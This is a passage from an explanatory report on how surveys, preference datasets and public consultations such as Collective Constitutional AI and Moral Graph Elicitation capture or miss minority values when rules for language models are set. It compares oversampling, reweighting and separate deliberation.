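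Oversampling raises $m$, whereas a different setting, such as a separate table or an anonymous form, may raise $v$. In this model, either can largely substitute for the other. With $v=0.3$, 32 members reach the same 86% that ten members reach with $v=0.9$. So if separate deliberation only makes people more willing to mention concerns they already have, an organiser could get much the same list by recruiting about three times as many members and seating them at any table.

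Even an ordinary survey of 1,000 people might do quite well at detecting the concern if it included an open question. With 20 members of the 2% minority and $v=0.3$, the concern would come up 71% of the time. But typically only one or two of the 1,000 answers would mention it, and an analyst could easily dismiss those as noise.

The substitution fails when $v$ is zero, because then no number of members is enough. $v$ can be zero when people can't yet put a concern into words, as in Fricker's case of Carmita Wood, or when the form has no place for it. The formula also overstates the benefit of recruiting more holders if they all stay silent for the same reason, such as distrust of the organiser, because their chances of speaking are then not independent.

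### Values that are missing from the options

Much of the data on what people want from AI comes from people choosing between answers written by a model. A preference can appear in such data only if one of the answers fits it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but if every reply is secular, even a sample of only religious people couldn't show that preference.

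To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four replies to each, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. For most prompts, those replies differed on traditional versus secular values or on security versus self-expression, two dimensions that political scientists had found in worldwide surveys. Preferences varied widely within every country, but these dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

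The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model drafted four replies independently, the usual way to produce options for raters, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. Asking one model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 44% of the comparisons, the dataset also includes the person's written reason, in which they could mention a value that none of the replies expressed.

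Zhang and colleagues had chosen the value dimensions from earlier literature, so they first ran a pilot to check whether they had missed any. About 200 people per country judged sets of replies, could describe an alternative if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal replies to four further prompts. The researchers then looked for values on their list and values missing from it. This method can find new values without group discussion, and it costs far less than an assembly. Zhang and colleagues concede that the pilot may have missed some values, since its samples were small and unrepresentative and people may not have expressed every relevant value.

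Soni and colleagues asked two small groups, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and professionals from India, to chat freely with an AI history tutor and label the values they saw in its answers, without a preset list. Each group then met to agree on the labels that mattered most. In the individual stage, students described the same passage about Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups complained of "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students emphasised slavery and the treatment of Indigenous people. A survey that asked both groups to rate the importance of avoiding bias would not have shown this difference.

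Soni and colleagues report that the exercise found priorities missing from standard tests of AI systems. A population sample might have found them too. No mixed group did the same open task, so the result may be due to the task rather than the choice of people.

### How far social groups differ

If social groups judged AI answers in much the same way, it would hardly matter how many members of each took part. Several large datasets can be used to check whether they do. In all of them, people gave their judgements without discussion.

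Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote down how an AI model should behave, then talked with language models about topics of their own choice and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Social background had some influence on the topics people chose. Women and non-binary people, for example, raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. The researchers tested associations between topics and identities, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Letting people choose the topic therefore gives a minority some chance to raise issues that a fixed questionnaire leaves out. But people from different backgrounds also asked very similar questions and still disagreed about the answers.

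*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) focuses on safety. Its main US set contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers heavily oversampled minorities by recruiting roughly equal numbers of raters from each combination of age group and race. After they removed careless raters, each conversation had ratings from the same 104 people, compared with a typical three to five raters. A larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

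Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together. In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Across all 1,340 conversations, however, race by itself had no clear effect on the ratings once the researchers held the other characteristics constant. An average over many conversations can hide a large disagreement about a few, and those few may be the ones a minority would want a rule about.

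Newer studies also find differences between groups, most of them moderate. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the five-point scale.) In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 raters judge AI-generated images. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, Black raters were more likely than White raters to give the higher score, with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability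 was 0.53 when raters were asked how harmful others would find it.

In the largest of these studies, model rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to talk to two models at once and choose the better one. Among 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. The method is less suited to studying values, because participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of overall comparisons. Ordinary conversations apparently gave them little reason to prefer one model's ethics to another's.

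Members of the same group also disagree a great deal. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Ali and colleagues found values between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within each of the groups they compared, such as Black raters, White raters, liberals and conservatives. A developer can therefore infer rather little about a person's judgement from their group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses that people with similar backgrounds can differ in meaningful ways.

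In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets explained 92% of the variance in whether people labelled them sexist. Annotators' demographics and unexplained variation accounted for the other 8%. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would apply the label were more than five times those of a White annotator. A group can therefore differ strongly from others on average even when demographics explain little of the total variation.

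All this fits Young's idea that people in a similar position share a perspective but not necessarily conclusions. It also affects $q$ in the discovery model, because if only some members of a minority hold a given concern, a group of one or two invited representatives may well include no one who holds it.

### How much oversampling would recover

Rastogi and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly. For each image, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They counted the images that the group would usually flag as unsafe and the others would usually pass. Black, Latino and South Asian raters each had between 24 and 28 such images, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 chosen for possible bias. The researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters were split, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary images.

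These cases appeared without any deliberation. But the raters were judging whether images were harmful, and "bias" was already one of the categories they could tick, so oversampling found new instances of a known value. Some of the 5,372 comments the raters wrote may contain a concern that fits no category, but the count of flagged images doesn't measure that.

Kirk and colleagues examined the opposite situation, in which a minority is missing. They repeatedly drew panels from their US sample, let each panel choose the language model it rated highest, and calculated how well that model would suit various groups. Panels of 100 White people chose models that suited the sample as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but left non-White people worse off. An organiser who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this. No model suited most people.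 Even the best had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

Extra ratings help only if the developer doesn't average them away. In 30% of the conversations in the DICES data, the majority of this deliberately balanced crowd chose "safe" where an expert had chosen "unsafe". The reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have been too strict, but balanced recruitment didn't stop a majority vote from discarding many objections. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in several ways and found that keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. This choice had a stronger effect than which social group supplied the ratings.

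These results suggest that an organiser should try oversampling and open questions before concluding that a minority has to meet separately. They don't show whether meeting would add anything further, and Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation might give different results from asking people one at a time.

### What reweighting undoes

A sample with extra members of a minority no longer mirrors the population. Pollsters correct for this by weighting each answer in proportion to the number of people it represents. Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from 22 demographic groups, then reweighted the results to match census figures.

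In the earlier example, the town invited 50 long-time residents and 50 newcomers, and the statement about language mistakes passed with 65 approvals. Long-time residents are 90% of the town but only 50% of this sample, so each of their answers should count 1.8 times, and each newcomer's answer 0.2 times. The 20 approvals from residents and 45 from newcomers then become

$$20\times1.8+45\times0.2=45,$$

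which is exactly the result of the original population sample. The statement fails again.

For a value that is already on the list, then, oversampling followed by reweighting should give the same overall answer as a plain population sample. The town learns much more about the newcomers but less about the town as a whole. A standard formula for the loss divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives

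$$\frac{100^2}{50\times1.8^2+50\times0.2^2}\approx61,$$

so the 100 weighted answers are about as informative about the whole town as 61 answers from a simple random sample.

An organiser can oversample a small group to draw up a list of concerns, then reweight the answers to count support for each one. If a participant writes a new concern in an open-ended response, it stays on the list whatever weight the answer gets.

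Whether to reweight the count is a value judgement, and it can change the result. In the balanced DICES sample, 61 of the 104 raters (59%) called the conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. A rough reweighting to approximate US population shares (58% White, 13% Black and 29% everyone else) lowers this to about 49%, just below a majority. The numbers of raters are small, so the reweighted figure could easily fall on either side of half. But a developer who follows the majority needs to decide beforehand whether that means a majority of the raters or of the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the general requirement, which is to state whose preferences define success.

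### Overlapping identities

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and an organiser who balances a sample by race and by gender separately can miss a difference that exists only in the combination. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a measure that helps to find such cases. They divide the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else:

$$\text{group association index}=\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}.$$

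An index above 1 means that members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders. In the main US set of DICES, neither gender nor age showed a significant effect by itself. But the index was 1.26 for White men, who tended strongly to call conversations safe, and 0.75 for White women. For Asian women it was 0.54, so they agreed considerably more with outsiders than with each other. A discussion group of these Asian women would have held very different views on this task, whatever experiences they shared.

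These figures are uncertain because there were only nine White men and nine Asian women. Even a pool that oversamples every minority has few people in each group once categories such as race and gender are combined. Homan and colleagues, who had 252 raters after adding the larger set, found that South Asian women reported more safety problems than White raters did, while East Asian women reported fewer. If they had grouped both as "Asian", the differences might have cancelled out.

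Rastogi and colleagues dealt with this by recruiting 23 to 25 people for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, 30 cells in all. The index was 1.04 for the youngest generation as a whole, hardly different from 1, but about 1.4 for its Black members. Adding one more yes-or-no characteristic, such as disability, would double the number of cells to 60 and require about 1,300 raters at the same density. Statistical models can reduce the number of raters needed by borrowing information across groups, but the results then depend on the models' assumptions. Petrova and colleagues adjust for age, ethnicity and politics separately, so their model has no term for an effect specific to, say, older Black conservatives.

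### People who never enter the sample

Weighting can correct the proportions among people who took part, but it can't add the views of those who didn't. Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, but their participants still differed from recent census figures, and they could only partly correct this. The participants were also all English speakers who do paid online tasks. The studies by Ali, Rastogi and Petrova and their respective colleagues recruited through the same online platform, Prolific, so all four studies may well share the same gaps.

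Very small groups are also hard to study separately. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous raters, and believed they were the first to analyze this group's ratings separately. To protect anonymity, they merged seven other raters into a category called "Other", made up of four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one who had chosen "Other" and two who gave no race. This category differed clearly from White raters, with about 2.6 times the odds of giving an answer other than "safe", but the combined result doesn't show which raters account for the difference.

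Citizens' assemblies have a similar problem, because the final lottery usually draws only from people who answered an invitation. Gasiorowska, in *Tools of Inclusion or Reproduction of Marginalisation?*, notes that researchers have rarely examined the whole selection process across many assemblies, and uses 16 Polish cases from 2016 to 2025 to ask which selection methods include disadvantaged people. In the town, a newcomer who can't read the invitation letter won't volunteer, and giving more weight to the ten newcomers who came would not reveal what that person would have added.

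## Consultations that sampled the whole population

Between 2023 and 2026, three research teams and OpenAI turned the views of broad groups of people into rules, or candidate rules, for language models. None of them held separate meetings for a minority group, so anyone who proposes such meetings has to show that they reveal something these cheaper methods missed.

One way to compare the projects is to look at what happens to a value that 5% of participants hold, about 50 people in a sample of 1,000. The outcome depends a lot on how the other participants react. The newcomers' statement about getting help without a relative seeing the question came from a single table, but 62 of the town's 100 residents approved it after reading it. Other values gain no support beyond the people who proposed them, because everyone else is indifferent or opposed.

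### How Collective Constitutional AI collected its rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research lab that tries to involve the public in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

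A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not include race because of limits in the company's tools. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had produced many off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter was much stricter than that, so the sample represents Americans who already took an interest in AI. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, the team also considered starting from affinity groups such as Black in AI and recruiting through their contacts, but chose a representative sample as a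 reasonable and manageable first step.

To show participants what a usable rule looks like, the researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements. Seven drew on the constitution Anthropic was then using for its Claude models, and several others were deliberately controversial. Two of the controversial ones concerned disadvantaged groups. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other was that it should correct historical injustices.

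Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform that several governments have used for public consultations. Polis displays a statement, and the participant clicks "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". After 30 votes, people could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number per submitted statement.)

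The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. This left 275 statements. A typical participant voted on about one in seven of them, and the average statement received at most 139 votes. About seven of those votes would have come from a group making up 5% of the participants.

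Anthropic called this an online deliberation process, but participants couldn't reply to each other or ask anyone to explain a statement. It was closer to what the OECD calls opinion giving. Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, participants read each other's proposals and could add to the agenda. Huang and colleagues suggest that real deliberation between participants might have produced "a more reflective public voice". Democracy Technologies, an online publication, judged that the process fell short of the standards for a citizens' assembly, partly because it was entirely digital and filtered out people who knew little about AI.

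*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critique of an earlier set of projects that OpenAI funded, describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process, uses statements from Polis as a starting point for in-person negotiation. In the American project, the public's involvement ended with the votes.

### The statements that divided participants

Polis places people on a two-dimensional map so that those who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. It found two opinion groups, with 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B. These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants, probably because the published chart uses data from before the researchers removed invalid entries.

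The researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of Group A that agrees by the share of Group B that agrees. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as they counted in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two texts to be similar in length because they had not adapted the training method and feared it might fail on a very different text. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement that 85% of each group agree with. More than half of the 275 statements scored below it.

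The cut-off therefore followed from the length of an existing document, and nobody had argued that a legitimate rule needs this much agreement. The cut-off was also very demanding. A statement that everyone in Group B agreed with still needed the agreement of at least 72% of Group A, and so of about 82% of all participants. The newcomers' statement about relatives, with 62% support, would have failed.

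Democracy Technologies reports that the division between the groups centred on the two seed statements about disadvantaged people. The first, "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", had 56% in favour and 25% against. The second, that the AI should "actively address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases", had 58% in favour and 27% against. Neither entered the constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, also lists the statement about marginalised communities among the most disputed. Huang and colleagues describe two other statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

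All four statements were seeds, which the researchers had written and marked in advance as potentially controversial. The consultation therefore measured support for these values rather than discovering them, and the support was too low for its rule. A demand from the other side of the argument, that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), also failed for lack of overall support. The finished text includes less contested instructions to avoid racism and sexism, to treat everyone equally well, and to accept people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds.

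*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of methods for aligning AI, criticises the process as majoritarian, arguing that the constitution contains what most voters wanted and leaves out minority views, including the values of Group B. But the researchers required far more than a majority, using a formula that they had chosen partly to protect small groups from "the tyranny of the majority". Both statements about disadvantaged people were excluded for this reason, even though more than half of the participants supported each one. The criticism is still partly right, because a veto protects a minority against rules it dislikes but doesn't help it to obtain a rule that others oppose.

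It is also unclear whose views Group B represented. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming that their data "spoke for" anyone. Without data on race, they couldn't have checked whether the groups divided along racial lines. Group B was about 35% of the people on the chart, far larger than most social minorities. Even if it had included every member of a 5% minority, they would have made up only about a seventh of the group. So there is no evidence that this smaller opinion group matched any social minority.

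The clearest success for a minority concern was disability. None of the seed statements mentioned it, but participants submitted three statements asking for AI that understands people with disabilities and is accessible to them. The researchers merged these into one principle, which had no close match in Anthropic's own text. We don't know whether disabled participants wrote the statements, since a relative or colleague might have done so. Either way, sampling the whole population turned up a value that matters particularly to a minority and that the developer had overlooked, without a separate meeting for that minority. However, the principle is very general and doesn't specify what its word "adaptable" would mean for somebody who uses a screen reader.

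A value that 5% of participants held could therefore enter the constitution if one of them submitted it, the moderators kept it and more than four in five of the others agreed when they saw it. It could not enter if only the original 5% agreed. If they all belonged to Group B, for example, about 14% of that group and nobody in Group A would agree, so the score would be zero.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall and suggest that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". Their index of polarisation is

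$$1-\left|\frac{\text{agree}}{\text{all votes}}-\frac{\text{disagree}}{\text{all votes}}\right|,$$

which is 1 when the two sides are equal in size and 0 when everybody is on one side. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass. But this index can't detect a small group that objects strongly. If 95% agree and 5% disagree, it is only 0.10. Agreement is also easier to reach on vague statements. The finished constitution tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", and hardly anyone would vote against either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

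### From the public's statements to a model

Three researchers independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus and reworded the results as 75 instructions, or principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Some repetition remained, with several principles about honesty or truthfulness and only one about disability. The researchers gave every principle the same weight, so a subject with several principles probably had more influence on the training. Nobody asked participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, and the researchers left such cases to the model.

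About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid. It had no close match for some of Anthropic's principles, including one about keeping content suitable for children and one against giving medical advice.

The researchers then trained two models, "Public" and "Standard", that differed only in their constitutions. The training data for both used the same prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A principle about disability, for example, can hardly influence training if no prompt raises the subject. The first versions of both models were irritating. One replied to "hey" with an apology for its previous harmful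 responses, and the team had to give the harmlessness data less weight in training.

The next table gives the main scores. For the last two rows, people talked with two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, and set the score of an existing Anthropic model, Claude Instant 1.2, at zero.

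| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The difference in the last row is barely statistically significant, and it isn't clear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. The gap of 22 Elo points is small in any case, since it means people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

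The clearest difference was in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) consists of questions about people that don't include enough information to answer them, and it tests whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories tested, with the largest improvements for disability status and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about disability may explain the improvement for disability status. No principle in the public constitution mentions physical appearance, though, so something else must have contributed as well. The result is encouraging for minorities, but it doesn't show that the model follows the values they would have chosen, because nobody had asked them separately what those were.

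On political questions, both models resembled liberal Americans more than conservative ones. The Public model resembled every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the Standard model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. The researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences, so these answers don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't directly test how well either model followed its constitution.

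### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that votes on Polis show agreement on comments, which may not express values. Two people who both approve "The AI should be fun" may mean quite different things by it. (They cite the comment about historical injustices and "The AI should not give advice" as comments that the American project found to be shared, but neither entered the constitution.) They propose Moral Graph Elicitation instead, in which nobody votes for or against a statement.

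The method uses a narrow definition of values, adapted from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Values are the criteria people use to make a choice, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because the first has nothing to do with what the person cherishes.

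Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts. One was from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering such a prompt and summarised it on a "values card", which was meant to capture more than a slogan. For example, a survey might record "pro-choice", but a card could describe the model encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Similarly, a survey might record obedience to a religious leader as the value behind a card about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

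Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation. Each judgement links two cards, and the links form the "moral graph". When answering, a model could use the values at the top of the graph for the situation.

In an invented example, the hundred residents of the town consider what the chatbot should do when a teenager types a question on his mother's behalf. In the interviews, 60 people care most about solving the problem quickly, 35 about getting every detail right and 5 about keeping the mother in charge of her own affairs. If each person voted for their own value, the mother's control would get 5% of the vote. Then 40 people compare speed with accuracy, and 28 of them judge accuracy wiser. Another 40 compare accuracy with the mother's control, and 30 of them judge her control wiser. These judgments put the mother's control at the top of the graph,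 although only five people chose it in the interviews.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that what they call "expert" values often rose to the top. These included values from women who had sought advice about an abortion, although nobody had defined these women as experts in advance. This is some evidence that people can recognise that a consideration is important even when it comes from experience they don't share. If so, a minority's experience can gain influence without the minority getting extra votes.

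Whether a value held by 5% of participants ranks high or low still depends on whether others find it wise when they read it. In a sample of 500, 25 people hold it, and at least one of them has to express it in the interview. Enough other participants then have to see the card. The interviewer, a language model, also influences the wording. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their approach is not well suited to some situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side wins what the other loses. Some claims by minorities are of this kind.

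Afterwards, 89.1% of the participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. But the remaining 11% are about 55 people, and could include every member of a 5% minority. Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what was important to them. This matters for Fraser's argument because it suggests that a private interview can help people articulate their values without a group. But an interviewer can't tell a woman that two others at the table are in the same situation, and learning this led to the newcomers' statement about relatives. The trial ended with the graph, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to later work.

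### Rankings of model answers

OpenAI's first large exercise of this kind was also a project of the Collective Intelligence Project. In June 2023, according to Democracy Technologies, about 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements about what making AI safe for the public should involve. They gave some of their highest rankings to the statements that people should understand what AI systems are and how they work, and that there should be enough regulation. They ranked worry about too much regulation last. OpenAI committed to further research on public input but did not specify any steps.

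OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey, described earlier, had more direct consequences, since OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec in response. If 5% of the roughly 1,000 participants held a particular value, that would be about 50 people, spread over many countries. As in Zhang and colleagues' example of the secular replies, these participants could express the value by ranking the four answers only if the answers differed on it. They could still mention it in a written explanation, but OpenAI's researchers would then have to notice it and decide that it justified a change.

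The overall agreement of about 80% between participants and the Spec wouldn't show whether the minority's values had been missed. Assuming everyone contributed equally to this figure, it would still be about 80% if the Spec matched none of the minority's rankings and about 84% of everyone else's. To find out, OpenAI would have to look at the disagreements group by group, which is possible only for groups that it knows about and that are large enough.

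### Grounded Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues used data from earlier studies to develop Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that can extract principles from what thousands of people have written, without a vote. It uses the reasons annotators gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, as in the exchange about the "flurk". It also uses the descriptions of good AI behaviour that participants in the PRISM study by Kirk and colleagues wrote before they talked to any model.

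A language model first splits each text into short principles. A second program converts each principle into a list of numbers, giving similar principles similar numbers, and groups the principles into clusters. For the PRISM descriptions, Bell and colleagues use a clustering method designed to keep small groups of similar views distinct. They set the number of clusters so that each should represent at least three principles. Five percent of PRISM's 1,500 participants is 75 people, easily enough to form their own cluster if they express their value in similar terms.

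Most of this protection disappears in the next stage. After merging near-duplicates, the method keeps only the five clusters whose members are closest together. This closeness measures how similarly people expressed an idea rather than how many people hold it, though Bell and colleagues treat it as a rough substitute for consensus. A value that 5% of people hold could survive if they all described it in almost the same words, while a more popular one could be dropped because people described it in many ways.

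The method selects the other five principles from the annotators' reasons, by testing how well each principle predicts which answers people preferred. The score is

$$\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{comparisons where the principle is relevant}+9}.$$

The added 9 penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that applies to 200 comparisons and predicts 140 correctly scores 0.67, while one that applies to only five and predicts all of them correctly scores 0.36. This is a sensible precaution against flukes, but it disadvantages a group whose concern comes up in few conversations.

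Under the ten resulting principles, the model should be factual, friendly, impartial and clear, among other things, and none mentions a particular group. Bell and colleagues compared them with ten principles from an older method that infers rules from preferences alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the new one, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new ones did no better. People apparently valued the combination, which covered ethics and safety as well as style. This is a problem for any procedure that accepts or rejects statements separately, as Polis did.

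Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list. The two models performed almost identically on the BBQ test of bias. But when the researchers read 100 of each model's answers to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the new principles and 37% from the model trained on the old ones. A standard test may therefore not detect a large effect of changing the constitution.

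Bell and colleagues emphasise that the method produces only candidate principles. Its scores don't measure public support, since nobody has seen the final principles before the selection, and stakeholders should discuss and ratify them before a developer uses them. If the method selected a value that came from 5% of the participants, the others would still have to consider it at that stage, but they would never consider a value it dropped unless somebody raised it again. A developer could reduce the risk of losing a minority's value by keeping many more than ten principles, which Bell and colleagues suggest one may wish to do in practice.

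### Public input in current constitutions

Democracy Technologies reported that Anthropic treated the model with the public constitution as an experiment and did not make it available to users. The company now consults far more people. It asked 52,000 Americans about their greatest hopes and concerns regarding AI for its Public Record survey, surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and held dozens of in-person focus groups. Anthropic presents this work as a way of understanding what people think. It is less directly connected to the model's training than the 2023 consultation, in which participants' votes determined which statements the model would learn from.

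Anthropic seeks advice on documents such as Claude's constitution through the dialogues, mentioned earlier, with clergy, philosophers and others. Its staff still decide what to do with the advice. OpenAI's staff also decide how to use the input they receive, although the company's 2025 survey led to identifiable changes in the Model Spec.

With 52,000 respondents, sample size is no longer the main obstacle for a small minority. A group making up 5% of respondents has 2,600 members, enough to estimate its support for a known value to within about 2 percentage points. Even a group of 1% has 520. But a survey about hopes and concerns doesn't ask people to choose between rules, and a concern that a few hundred people mention can enter the constitution only if a staff member decides to turn it into a rule.

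## What happens when a minority deliberates on its own

A survey of 52,000 people includes many members of a small minority, but each answers alone. In a discussion, what people say also depends on who is listening. Supporters of separate meetings expect members of a minority to speak more freely, and to notice more, when everyone present is in a similar situation. Critics expect them to talk each other into more extreme views. Researchers have tested both expectations, though often with groups that differ from a minority in an important way.

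Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, distinguish groups by whether their members share an opinion, a social position or an identity. In a debate on citizenship for immigrants, for example, a group in which most people already favour immigration shares an opinion. Immigration lawyers, or employers who depend on immigrant workers, share a social position but may disagree about the law. People who see themselves as Mexican-American share an identity. The argument for minority meetings, which relies on Young's idea of a shared perspective, concerns groups that share a social position, but most of the experiments have brought together people who share an opinion.

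### Why company changes what people say

Psychologists call the only member of a disadvantaged group in a discussion a "token". According to Abdullah and colleagues, tokens often feel that everyone is watching them and will take whatever they say as the view of their whole group. In the town hall example, a lone newcomer who wants the chatbot to correct her mistakes may worry that other newcomers would call this disloyal. One who objects to corrections may worry about confirming a prejudice that newcomers are touchy. Managing these impressions takes attention, and some tokens withdraw.

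Random seating in small groups would leave most members of a very small minority without another member in their group. An organiser could prevent that without a separate meeting by seating them in twos or threes, but they would still be heavily outnumbered.

People in the same position also have more relevant experience to pool. Suppose that a fifth of newcomers have let a relative type their questions and regretted it. If one of them mentions this at a table with nine other newcomers, the chance that at least one of the nine has done the same is 87% ($1-0.8^9$). If the other nine are long-time residents, there is almost no chance of this, and they will probably take her story as one person's bad luck.

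In 2023, Britain's National Centre for Social Research brought together 75 people with experience of housing problems to advise the charity Shelter on its election campaign. They spent the first workshop describing those problems and discussed policies only in later ones. In *More than our experiences*, Cummins (2023) thinks that participants took some comfort from being with people who had similar experiences, and that they might not have felt this among a cross-section of the public. But there was no mixed group for comparison, and Cummins adds that a mini-public could also benefit from starting this way. Part of the comfort may therefore have come from having time to settle in.

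Separate discussion can also show people that their peers disagree. People tend to overestimate how many of their peers share a preference, which psychologists call the "false consensus effect". Some then hide their doubts and repeat what they take to be their group's position. Abdullah and colleagues mention an experiment in which people liked the same policy better if they thought their own party had proposed it. At a table of newcomers, a woman who would like corrections might find that two others want them too. So a separate meeting can also remove a value from the list, if few members turn out to support a demand that everyone had attributed to the group.

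A minority that meets separately can also decide for itself what to discuss first. Organisers write the briefing papers and choose the experts, but even experienced organisers can't foresee every concern. They are most likely to miss one when participants have to choose from a fixed set of options, as in some citizens' juries. A mixed forum can let people add their own issues, but a member of a small minority then needs the others to take an interest.

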